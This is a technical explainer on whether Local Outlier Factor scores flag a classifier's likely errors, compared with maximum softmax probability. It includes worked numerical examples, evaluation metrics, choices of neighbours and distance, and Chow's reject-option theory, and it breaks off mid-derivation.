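# Do local outlier scores flag the inputs a classifier will get wrong?

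## The task: finding wrong answers when no label is available

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "clear" for a chest X-ray, or one of a thousand kinds of object for a photograph. Developers fit it to training data, which consists of examples whose classes (their labels) people have already supplied, and then use it on inputs that nobody has labelled. It gives an answer for every input, but some answers are wrong, and users can't tell which from the answers alone.

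Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute rather more than a class. For each class i the last layer produces a number zᵢ, and the softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier gives three classes the values 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest share. That share, here 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual measure of the classifier's confidence.

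Another possible warning sign comes from the input alone. The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares the density of points around an input with the density around its nearest neighbours in a stored reference set, usually the training data. A value of about 1 is ordinary, and a value well above 1 means that the input is in a sparser region than its neighbours. A classifier has had few examples to learn from in such a region, so one might expect it to make more mistakes there.

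### Why the errors stay hidden

Before release, developers measure the error rate on test examples with known labels. After release, most inputs have no labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) explains that in medicine, a label costs money, takes a person's time, or depends on something that has not happened yet. One of the paper's tasks is to predict whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) adds that in clinical use, the system's recommendation may change the outcome. If a warning leads to treatment and the patient recovers, the record makes a good prediction look like a false alarm.

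Late labels can be nearly as bad as none. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier that deteriorated while handling 300 cases a day, with an alarm set to go off once its precision had dropped by more than 5 per cent. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when labels were instant, but never within the simulated period when they were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes. A second monitor, which tracked changes in 22 input features and needed no labels, raised scattered alerts even before any decline, and these were unrelated to the size of the change.

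Those monitors concern a whole stream of cases. A score such as MSP or LOF attaches to a single input at the moment of the answer, so an operator can act on that one case: withhold the answer, send the input to a person, or let the answer through and log it for later study. Each flag has a price. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system that classifies images of industrial surface defects, any answer with a confidence below 0.90 goes to human review. On 270 test images the rule sent 237 to a person. It caught both of the classifier's errors, but both were among the 14 images with a confidence below 0.60, so a lower threshold would have done the same job with 14 reviews. (Nobody could have known that threshold without the labels.)

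It also matters whose cases the system leaves unanswered. In *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)*, Hasler and Fischer (2024) generated artificial data for two overlapping groups, which they treated as ill and healthy people, and gave the classifier the true probabilities. Accuracy hardly changed until the classifier was answering fewer than about 30 per cent of cases. The accuracy curve also didn't show that most of the mistakes were healthy people labelled as ill.

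### Three sources of error

Some inputs resemble two classes. A hastily written digit could be a 4 or a 9, and more training will not help because the image doesn't contain enough evidence to tell which. Such an input can lie close to many training examples of both classes.

Other inputs are legitimate but rare, such as a scan of a patient with unusual anatomy. They come from the same source as the training data, so they are in-distribution. An expert may find the correct answer obvious, but the classifier was trained on few similar cases and learned them poorly.

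Foreign inputs, or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, come from a different source than the training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears. It can still correctly label an ape of a breed absent from the training data, but it has no correct label for a picture of a house number. The classifier's confidence doesn't always reveal a foreign input either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. The paper also notes that an outlier may come from a thinly populated part of the training distribution. A high LOF alone therefore cannot distinguish a rare input from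 a foreign one.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, similarly divide the reasons for withholding an answer. Ambiguity rejection covers overlapping classes and mistakes in the training labels. Novelty rejection covers rare inputs and changes of source, where the classifier had little or no data. LOF is by construction a novelty score, so it can flag few of a classifier's errors if most of them come from overlapping classes.

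### What each detection task counts as success

Researchers have studied these errors as separate problems, and a method that does well on one can fail on another. Misclassification detection, also known as failure prediction, uses only in-distribution inputs and tests how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. It targets errors on ambiguous and rare inputs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether a score can identify inputs from outside the training distribution, regardless of whether the classifier gets them right. Jaeger and colleagues object that this rewards the wrong thing, because a detector gets credit for accepting an in-distribution input even when the classifier gets it wrong.

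Selective prediction, which goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, covers all three sources. It uses a classifier h, a confidence score g and a threshold τ. For an input x, the system returns h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Any score can serve as g, including LOF with its sign reversed.

A single score may not be enough to decide which answers to accept. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) require an answer to pass thresholds on two scores, one for whether the input belongs to the training distribution and one for whether the answer is likely to be correct. They count every accepted out-of-distribution (OOD) input as a failure, along with ordinary errors. On their image benchmarks, adding the OOD score helped clearly when the OOD images were very unlike the training images, but only marginally when they were similar.

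### The confidence score to beat

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made maximum softmax probability (MSP) the standard of comparison. The paper ranks examples by MSP to predict both whether a trained classifier will err on an example and whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data.

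MSP was misleading as a probability. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91 per cent, and the average was 86 per cent on the digits it got wrong. MSP was still useful for ranking answers, because wrong ones tended to have a lower MSP than right ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random wrong answer has a lower MSP than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.97 for the digits, 0.93 for small photographs in ten classes, 0.87 for photographs in a hundred classes and 0.82 for film reviews.

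Jaeger and colleagues tested confidence scores from several research traditions on six image collections. None of the published alternatives beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of failures, although some did better on entirely new classes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still treat maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the standard failure predictor, but they note that it reduces everything the network has computed about an input to one number and doesn't flag errors made with high confidence.

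A fair comparison with the MSP has to avoid rounding error. At the usual 32-bit precision, many top probabilities round to exactly 1, so the MSP can no longer rank those inputs. Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding alone cut the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86 for one accurate network on the ten-class photographs. An outlier score may therefore beat a rounded MSP only because of the rounding.

The margin between the top two class probabilities is another confidence score that can be computed from the classifier's output alone, and it can rank inputs differently from MSP. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of two images with class probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). MSP ranks the first image higher, while the margin ranks the second higher, 0.32 against 0.21. Rescaling the probabilities to match observed accuracy, however, rarely changes the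 order of the inputs, according to Rabanser and Papernot (2025) in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, and that order determines which answers the system withholds.

### Ten inputs, two scores

The ten inputs below are invented, and all are in-distribution. They are sorted by MSP, from most to least confident. The last two columns show what happens if the system accepts every answer down to that row and withholds the rest.

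| Input | MSP | LOF | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1.00 | right | 10% | 0 |
| B | 0.98 | 1.05 | right | 20% | 0 |
| C | 0.96 | 1.60 | right | 30% | 0 |
| D | 0.93 | 2.10 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.98 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| F | 0.86 | 1.10 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| G | 0.81 | 1.01 | right | 70% | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| H | 0.72 | 1.20 | right | 80% | 1/8 = 0.13 |
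| I | 0.55 | 1.02 | wrong | 90% | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| J | 0.48 | 1.30 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 0.30 |

The AUROC of MSP is the fraction of pairs, each made of one wrong answer and one right answer, in which the wrong answer has the lower MSP. With three wrong answers and seven right ones, there are 21 pairs. D has a lower MSP than three of the right answers, and I and J have a lower MSP than all seven, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. For LOF, the wrong answer should have the higher value. D has a higher LOF than all seven right answers, J than six and I than three, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

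Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, and lower values are better. Here it is the average of the last column, 0.141. Ordering the inputs by LOF instead gives 0.153, and a random order would give 0.30 on average. Even a perfect order would give an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the system also answers the inputs it gets wrong. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives a formula for the best possible value, which for three errors in ten inputs is (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/10, or 0.065. A better outlier score could lower AURC no further than this, because it changes only the order of the inputs, not which ones the classifier gets wrong.

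AURC weights confident errors heavily. D alone accounts for 0.110 of the 0.141 because it is accepted early, when there are few other accepted answers to lower the error rate. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as a flaw and propose dividing the accepted errors by all inputs, not just the accepted ones. Averaged over coverage, their measure gives 0.10 for MSP and 0.11 for LOF. MSP is slightly ahead on both measures here, but the new measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of the six datasets in their benchmark.

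Precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, depends on how often the classifier errs, but AUROC does not. If the system flags every answer with an MSP below 0.75, it flags H, I and J. Two of these are wrong, so the precision is 67 per cent. Adding nine exact copies of each right answer gives 70 right answers and still three wrong ones, which lowers the error rate from 30 to 4 per cent. The AUROC stays at 0.81, since 170 of 210 pairs are now in the correct order. But the same threshold now flags ten copies of H along with I and J, so the precision drops to 2 in 12, or 17 per cent.

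Researchers disagree about which metric to report. Hendrycks and Gimpel considered AUROC less than ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, and added the area under the precision–recall curve. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) counters that AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning at any error rate, and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also finds no grounds for calling it misleading. Both are right about AUROC as a measure of ranking, but whoever staffs the review desk still needs to know the precision at the threshold in use, because most of the flagged answers can be correct even when AUROC is respectable.

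### The question about LOF

For a fixed classifier and in-distribution inputs, the first question is whether the chance of an error, P(error | LOF = s), rises with s. If it does, LOF is a warning sign. The second question is whether the chance of an error still rises with LOF among inputs that have the same MSP, that is, whether P(error | LOF = s, MSP = m) rises with s when m is held fixed. Where the classifier already supplies a confidence, LOF is worth computing only if the answer to this second question is yes.

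The invented table shows how a weaker score could still help. At 70 per cent coverage, MSP alone accepts the wrong answer D and LOF alone accepts the wrong answer I, so each makes one error in seven accepted answers. A rule that withholds any answer with an MSP below 0.6 or a LOF above 2 removes D, I and J and leaves no errors at the same coverage, but only because the thresholds were chosen knowing which answers were wrong. Real scores often overlap far more than these two. Shin and Kim measured distances in a network's inner layer and found that comparing an input with training examples of its predicted class, instead of with all training examples, raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with MSP, the advantage fell to about 0.2 points.

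## Computing a local outlier factor for a new input

Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, designed the Local Outlier Factor to find exceptional records in databases, such as signs of fraud in online trade. Earlier methods applied one distance limit to the whole database. To show the problem with this, Breunig and colleagues invented 502 points, with 400 in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and two outside both. One of the two outside points is closer to the tight cluster than neighbours in the loose cluster usually are to each other. A single limit therefore cannot flag that point without also flagging points in the loose cluster. The Local Outlier Factor avoids this problem by comparing each point with its own neighbours.

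### From distances to a ratio

The calculation needs a reference set, a distance d between any two inputs, and a whole number k, the number of neighbours to consider. For a new input x, it has four steps.

1. For every reference point o, find the k-distance: the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference points.

2. Find the k reference points nearest to x, and for each of them compute the reachability distance:

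   reach(x, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(x, o)}

3. Take the inverse of the average reachability distance. This is the local reachability density (lrd), which is LOF's estimate of local density:

   lrd(x) = 1 / average of reach(x, o) over the k neighbours o

4. Compare the neighbours' densities with that of x:

   LOF(x) = average of lrd(o) over the k neighbours o / lrd(x)

The densities lrd(o) in the last step come from the same formula, applied to each reference point and its own neighbours in the reference set.

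The reachability distance from x to o equals the ordinary distance when x is far from o, and the k-distance of o when x is very close. This makes the density estimate less sensitive to small differences in position inside a cluster. A larger k smooths the estimate more.

If a reference point has at least k exact duplicates, its average reachability distance is zero, so its density is infinite. To avoid this, Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different positions, which matters for tables with many repeated rows.

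### Two new inputs worked by hand

Suppose that each input is a single number, that k is 2, and that the reference set has a tight group of four points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a loose group of four points at 10, 12, 14 and 16. In the tight group, the k-distance is 0.2 for the two end points and 0.1 for the two middle points. The average reachability distance is 0.15 for all four, so each has a density of 1/0.15, or 6.67. The loose group has the same shape at twenty times the scale, so its points have an average reachability distance of 3 and a density of 0.33.

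Two new inputs now arrive, at 0.8 and at 18.

| Step | Input at 0.8 | Input at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearest reference points | 0.3 and 0.2 | 16 and 14 |
| Distances to them | 0.5 and 0.6 | 2 and 4 |
| Their k-distances | 0.2 and 0.1 | 4 and 2 |
| Reachability distances | 0.5 and 0.6 | 4 and 4 |
| Density of the input | 1/0.55 = 1.82 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Average density of the neighbours | 6.67 | 0.33 |
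| LOF | 3.67 | 1.33 |

The reachability distance makes a difference only for the input at 18. That input is 2 away from the point at 16, but the point's second-nearest neighbour is 4 away, so the calculation uses 4.

Breunig and colleagues proved that LOF lies between two bounds. The lower bound is the smallest reachability distance from the input to its neighbours, divided by the largest from those neighbours to their own neighbours. The upper bound is the largest distance from the input divided by the smallest from its neighbours. For the input at 0.8, the bounds are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and 0.6/0.1 = 6. Multiplying every distance by the same number changes neither these ratios nor LOF. An input at 26 has the same relative position to the loose group as 0.8 has to the tight one, and its LOF is also 3.67.

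### Low density and high LOF are different claims

A simpler score is the k-nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance from the input to its k-th nearest reference point. With k = 2, it is 0.6 for the input at 0.8 and 4 for the input at 18, so it ranks 18 as more suspect. LOF ranks 0.8 as more suspect, even though by its own estimate the reference data are about seven times denser around 0.8 than around 18. The input at 18 gets a lower LOF score because it is the next place in an evenly spaced row, and its neighbours have almost as much empty space around them as it has.

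A high LOF means that the reference data are sparser around an input than around its neighbours. An input can have few reference data near it without having a high LOF, and the reverse is also possible. In a test with synthetic clusters, Breunig and colleagues found a LOF of 1 for every point in two uniform clusters, although one cluster was much denser than the other.

LOF can miss inputs in an evenly sparse region, where a classifier has had few training examples. Suppose a hospital's training data include only a handful of patients over 90, whose measurements vary widely. A new patient of that age may get a LOF near 1, even though the distance to the nearest training cases would be large. A younger patient just outside a very tight group can get a high LOF despite having hundreds of similar cases nearby.

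LOF can also change abruptly between groups. An input at 6.0 has the reference points 10 and 0.3 as its two nearest neighbours, and its LOF is 17. At 6.2 the two nearest are 10 and 12, and the LOF is 1.6. The distance to the second-nearest neighbour barely changes, from 5.7 to 5.8, but LOF falls because that neighbour is no longer a point from the tight group.

Neither score is better at finding outliers on every dataset. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, tested how well both scores find labelled outliers in 480 artificial datasets, each with two clusters, and 393 real ones. When the two artificial clusters varied in the same number of independent directions, the scores did about equally well. When the numbers differed, both got worse, and the plain distance got worse faster because it tended to pick out points from the cluster with more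 directions. The study did not test whether either score flags a classifier's mistakes.

### Scoring new inputs against a fixed reference set

Breunig and colleagues looked for outliers within a single set, so each point they scored was also a possible neighbour of the others. Scoring inputs to a deployed classifier instead uses a fixed reference set, and a new input never becomes a neighbour of another point. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, in the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, calls the first task outlier detection and the second novelty detection.

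Scoring inputs against a fixed reference set and adding them to the set before scoring can give opposite results. Suppose that three similar inputs arrive at 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. Scored one by one against the eight reference points, they get 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8. If they are added to the set, each has the other two as its nearest neighbours, and the scores drop to 0.9, 1.3 and 0.9. With a fixed reference set, an input's score doesn't depend on what else arrived that day, so a sudden run of similar strange inputs can't lower one another's scores.

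In scikit-learn, the setting novelty=True selects this mode. The manual warns against using it to score the training data, because a training point then counts as its own neighbour. With k = 2, a stray training point at 5 has a LOF of 32 when compared with the other points, but only 16 when scored as if it were new. An alarm threshold based on such scores will be too low. The library stores the correct training scores separately.

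### Choosing k

The score depends strongly on k, the number of neighbours. For the input at 0.8, LOF is 3.67 with k = 2, 2.36 with k = 3 and exactly 1 with k = 4. Each group has only four points, so with k = 4 the fourth neighbour of every point in the tight group is in the loose group, nearly 10 away. All the k-distances rise to about 10, and the gap between 0.3 and 0.8 is then too small to affect the score.

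If k is too small, ordinary points can look like outliers by chance. Breunig and colleagues found that with k below about 10, some points in perfectly uniform data had a LOF well above 1. Since LOF doesn't rise or fall steadily with k, they suggest computing it for a range of k values and keeping the highest score. They recommend a lower limit of at least 10 for this range, and found that 10 to 20 generally worked well. In one of their examples, with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points, the members of the smallest cluster stood out as outliers for k between 10 and 35, while those of the middle cluster began to stand out only at k = 45. Whether 35 similar points should count as a small cluster or as outliers depends on the application.

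Later researchers have used many rules for choosing k. *Comparison of Outlier Detection Algorithms on String Data* (2026) lists three from the literature: 5 times the logarithm of the number of points, 3 per cent of the number of points, and a constant 30. For 50,000 reference points, these give about 54 (with natural logarithms), 1,500 and 30. The paper also cites researchers who object that such rules lack justification, and who instead choose k on the assumption that a point's score should usually be similar to its neighbours' scores. In tests of *SoftPatch+* (2024), a method for detecting anomalies in images, results were better with k above 5, and beyond that the choice of k made little difference as long as it was not too large.

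scikit-learn uses 20 unless told otherwise. For a classifier, the main thing to check is the size of the smallest group of training examples that ought to count as normal. If the data contain only 12 examples of a rare condition, a k of 20 forces each of them to take neighbours from elsewhere, and all 12 may look like outliers.

### Choosing the distance and the reference set

Most users take the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which adds up squared differences over all features, so the units matter. If a table records age in years and income in euros, a difference of 1,000 euros counts for far more than a difference of 50 years. Duval, Boucher and Pigeon (2022), in *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles*, rescaled every feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before scoring 7.4 million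 car journeys for an insurer. They also placed the time of day on a circle and used two coordinates for it, because 23:59:59 and 00:00:00 are as far apart as possible when time is measured in seconds since midnight.

Distances between raw pixels or letters are a poor measure of how similar two photographs or texts are in meaning, so researchers usually measure distance in feature space, between the vectors that a neural network computes in an inner layer. Some tests on images use a separate reference set for each class.

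What counts as unusual depends on the reference set. Duval and colleagues scored each journey twice, once against the same car's other journeys and once against those of all cars. A 200-kilometre trip at three o'clock on a Tuesday morning is odd for drivers in general but may be routine for one particular car. If LOF is meant to show where a classifier had few examples to learn from, the natural reference set is the classifier's training data. Data collected later would show what is usual now, but the classifier may never have seen such inputs.

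### Contaminated reference data

A reference set can contain the kind of input the score should flag. Adding two stray records at 0.78 and 0.82 to the eight reference points lowers the LOF of the new input at 0.8 from 3.67 to exactly 1, because its two nearest neighbours are now the strays, which are as isolated as it is.

According to *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024), avoiding this masking requires a k larger than the biggest group of outliers, so that each outlier also has ordinary points among its neighbours. Raising k to 3 in the example brings the score back up only to 1.48, compared with 2.36 for the clean set. The scikit-learn documentation likewise recommends a larger k, such as 35, when more than a tenth of the data are outliers.

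Another remedy is to clean the reference set first. *SoftPatch+* uses LOF to discard the most outlying image features before storing the rest. Its results in deciding whether a whole image was anomalous usually got worse when it discarded less than 10 per cent of the features, which left noise in the set, or more than 35 per cent, which removed a large share of the normal examples.

When the aim is to predict a classifier's errors, whether to remove the strays at 0.78 and 0.82 depends on whether their labels are correct. If they were correctly labelled training examples, the classifier has learned from them, so a lower score for a new input between them is reasonable, and removing them would make the region look less familiar than it is. If their labels were wrong, a new input there gets a low LOF even though the classifier may have learned the mistake.

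### Choosing the threshold

By default, scikit-learn treats an input as an outlier when its LOF is above 1.5, so it would flag the input at 0.8 but not the one at 18. The library's *LocalOutlierFactor* page gives the threshold as −1.5 because the library stores the score with its sign reversed.

According to the page, this threshold follows the original paper. In that paper, Breunig and colleagues analyze 375 German football players by games played, goals per game and position. They discuss the five players with a LOF above 1.5, including a goalkeeper who had scored seven goals from penalty kicks. They do not derive the threshold or give evidence that it suits other data. An ice hockey player in the same paper had a LOF of 6.0.

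Users can instead specify what share of the training data to treat as outliers, and the library sets the threshold to match. That share may be unrelated to the classifier's error rate. To set a threshold for catching mistakes, users need inputs for which they know whether the classifier was right.

### What many dimensions do to distances

Each feature of an input counts as one dimension, so a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per dimension. As the number of dimensions increases, the average distance grows in proportion to the square root of that number, while the spread around the average stays roughly constant. All distances therefore become nearly equal in relative terms, an effect known as concentration.

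Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate how similar distances become in high dimensions, using 10,000 distances between random points from a bell-shaped distribution. In 300 dimensions, no distance is below 20 and most are about 25. Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise can change which point that is.

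Concentration affects LOF because a ratio of two nearly equal distances is close to 1. Angiulli (2019) proved in *CFOF* that when features are independent and identically distributed, LOF values concentrate as the number of dimensions grows, whether k is fixed or a fixed share of the data. In simulations with 1,000 points and k = 50, all values approached 1. The plain k-nearest-neighbour distance also concentrates. When all LOF values are close to 1, a threshold of 1.5 flags nothing. The ranking, and therefore AUROC, can still stay the same, because even tiny differences put inputs in order.

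The same difference in density changes LOF less as the number of dimensions grows. If data fill m dimensions evenly, making them ten times sparser multiplies the distances between neighbours by 10^(1/m), which is 10 in one dimension, 1.26 in ten and 1.02 in a hundred. An input in a spot ten times sparser than its neighbours' surroundings would therefore have a LOF of about 1.26 in ten dimensions. Anderberg and colleagues correct for this by raising each ratio of distances to the power of the local number of dimensions. In their tests, the corrected score performed better overall than both LOF and the plain distance.

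What matters is the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the inputs vary, which is usually much smaller than the number of features. Pixels in a photograph depend on one another, for example, and images of a given kind may vary in only a few dozen independent ways. Breunig and colleagues ran LOF on television images described by 64 colour features and still found sensible outliers, with LOF values of up to 7. Having many features therefore doesn't rule LOF out, but anyone using it should check the spread of the scores before trusting a threshold.

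High-dimensional data also produces hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point occurs in other points' lists of k nearest neighbours. The average count is k by definition, but in high dimensions a few points have very high counts and many have none. This happens because distances concentrate. When all points are about equally far apart, a point slightly closer to the centre of the data is slightly closer to nearly all the others.

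The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) becomes less local when the same few points, called hubs, are neighbours of very different inputs. LOF then compares the density around each of these inputs with the density around the hubs, rather than around similar examples. Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five large language models and found that distances between the models' internal representations generally produced them. They advise using such distances only with a method for reducing hubs. LOF computed on a network's features can have the same problem.

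### The cost of searching for neighbours

The k-distances and densities of the reference points never change, so an operator can compute them once before deployment and store them. A new input then requires one search for its k nearest reference points, followed by a few additions and divisions. Trying several values of k adds little computation, because one search with the largest k also finds the neighbours for every smaller k.

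The search can take a lot of computation. The simplest method is to measure the distance from the input to every reference point. With a million reference points and 512 features each, that takes about half a billion multiplications per input, and the stored set occupies 2 gigabytes at the usual 32-bit precision. When there are few dimensions, an index that sorts the points by region lets the search skip most of them. In the experiments of Breunig and colleagues, the index worked very well with 2 and 5 dimensions but lost much of its advantage with 10 and 20.

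Keeping only a random sample of the reference set also saves time. Sampling thins all regions by about the same proportion, so the ratios in LOF should stay roughly the same for large groups. But a small group may be left with too few examples to supply all k neighbors. For example, keeping a random tenth of 100 similar examples leaves about 10, which is fewer than the default k of 20.

### Labels and answers play no part

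None of the four steps uses the reference data's labels or the classifier's prediction. scikit-learn's function for fitting LOF accepts labels only for consistency with the library's other functions, and ignores them. Shuffling all the training labels at random and training a useless classifier on them would leave every input's LOF unchanged. If two classifiers predict different classes for an input, its LOF is the same for both, although at least one of them is wrong. Measuring distances in feature space changes this slightly, because the network's training shapes the vectors, but LOF still doesn't use the class the network predicted. Other neighbour scores do use the labels or the predicted class.

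The tight group from the worked example shows how an input can have a low LOF and still be hard to classify. Suppose the points at 0 and 0.1 belong to one class and those at 0.2 and 0.3 to another. A new input at 0.15 lies exactly on the border, and the reference data don't favour either class. Its LOF is 0.67, lower than that of any point in the reference set, because it has close neighbours on both sides.

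## When errors should be expected in sparse regions

How the classes overlap determines whether errors usually lie in dense regions, like the input at 0.15, or in sparse ones. Two invented examples illustrate the two cases.

### Two classes, close together and far apart

Each input is a single number from one of two equally likely classes. Both classes follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The class means are −1 and 1 in the first example, and −3 and 3 in the second. The classifier assigns inputs below 0 to the class with the lower mean and inputs above 0 to the other class, and no classifier can do better than this.

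| | Means −1 and 1 | Means −3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 16% | 0.13% |
| Density of inputs at the boundary (0) | 0.242 | 0.0044 |
| Density of inputs at each class mean | 0.226 | 0.199 |
| AUROC of low density as a warning sign | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Share of all errors that lie among the sparsest 1% of inputs | 0.005% | 77% |
| Error rate among the sparsest 1% of inputs | 0.08% | 10% |

When the means are −1 and 1, the density is highest at the boundary and falls steadily on both sides. The chance of an error also falls, from 50 per cent at 0 to 12 per cent at 1 and 0.25 per cent at 3. Sorting the inputs from sparsest to densest therefore exactly reverses the best possible order. The best order has an AUROC of 0.80, while sorting by low density has an AUROC of 0.20, far below the 0.50 expected from random guessing.

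When the means are −3 and 3, the boundary lies in a nearly empty gap, so low density becomes a very good warning sign of errors. But it also flags inputs below about −5.8 or above about 5.8, which are even rarer than inputs at the boundary, though the classifier almost never gets them wrong. These inputs make up about half of the sparsest 1 per cent. If the classifier's class probabilities are correct, its confidence avoids this problem, and the 1 per cent of inputs with the lowest top class probability contain 91 per cent of the errors.

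Low density works as an error flag in the example where the classifier makes few errors, partly because a score that flags few inputs can catch only a few errors. If a score flags 2 per cent of inputs and the classifier gets all of them wrong, those inputs still account for only 2 of the 16 percentage points of error in the first example. A classifier with a high error rate must make most of its mistakes on inputs that are not particularly rare.

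### The low-density separation assumption

The second example satisfies the low-density separation assumption from semi-supervised learning, which trains classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) defines this assumption as the decision boundary should lie in a low-density region. This is equivalent to assuming that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class, since a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster.

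The book's example is telling a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1. An image exactly on the boundary between the two would probably look like a very elongated zero, and people rarely write zeros that way. If most classification problems were like this, a classifier's doubtful inputs would usually be outliers.

Chapelle and Zien (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, describe training methods that assume classes are separated by low-density regions and place the classifier's boundary there. But moving the boundary doesn't change where the classes overlap. If they overlap inside a cluster, a classifier with its boundary in a nearby gap will make its errors in the cluster, where the data is dense.

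Zhu (2007), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey*, gives two heavily overlapping Gaussians as a case where the assumption fails, because the best boundary runs through the densest region. He adds that such a mismatch is hard to detect in advance. In another of his examples, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only two labelled examples are a positive one at 0.1 and a negative one at 0.9. The boundary could be at 0.2 or at 0.6 and the density of inputs would be the same, so unlabelled data can't show where it is. LOF would be close to 1 throughout, wherever the errors were.

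### Chow's rule: density drops out

C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 established the best rule for withholding answers when the class probabilities are known. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and withholding an answer costs c. Let p(i|x) be the true probability that input x belongs to class i. Answering with class i then costs 1 − p(i|x) on average, so the best answer is the most probable class, with an expected cost of

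r(x) = 1 − maxᵢ p(i|x)

Withholding is cheaper whenever r(x) > c. If the system always takes the cheaper option, its average cost over all inputs is

∫ p(x) · min{r(x), c} dx

where p(x) is the density of inputs at x. The density determines how much each input contributes to the total, but it multiplies the cost of answering and the cost of withholding equally. It can't change which of them is lower. A rare input and a common one with the same top class probability should therefore get the same treatment.

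*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 to illustrate the rule. With two classes, the system withholds its answer whenever the probability of the positive class is between 0.2 and 0.8. In the example with means −1 and 1, this covers every input within 0.69 of the boundary, which is the densest third of the data. Withholding these inputs lowers the error rate from 16 per cent on all inputs to 6.8 per cent on the rest. With means −3 and 3, the same rule withholds only 0.2 per cent of inputs, all from the sparse gap between the classes.

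Operators often can't assign a loss to a withheld answer, but Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that they don't need one to rank the inputs. The best ranking is by expected loss, whether the aim is to minimize total expected loss with a set loss for withholding, maximize coverage at a given selective risk, or minimize selective risk at a given coverage. The three aims differ only in the threshold and the treatment of ties.

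The result also holds for a classifier that doesn't always choose the most probable class. If h(x) is the class it predicts, then r(x) becomes 1 − p(h(x)|x), the true chance that this prediction is wrong. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order as r(x) detects mistakes as well as r(x) does, so LOF matches this ideal if it rises with r(x) and does worse otherwise.

Chow's rule requires known class probabilities and no foreign inputs. When either condition fails, density can matter again. A deployed classifier has only estimates of the class probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that applying the rule to inaccurate estimates no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

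### Foreign inputs bring density back

Suppose that a share π of the inputs is foreign. Let p_in(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs at x and p_out(x) that of foreign ones. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, add three costs to the cost of a wrong answer:

- ε₁ for withholding the answer to an in-distribution input
- ε₂ for answering a foreign input
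- ε₃ for withholding the answer to a foreign input, which is lower than ε₂ but may not be zero, since somebody may have to deal with the input

At a given x, answering contributes (1 − π) p_in(x) r(x) + π p_out(x) ε₂ to the average cost. Withholding contributes (1 − π) p_in(x) ε₁ + π p_out(x) ε₃. Dividing both by (1 − π) p_in(x) and rearranging gives the rule: withhold the answer if

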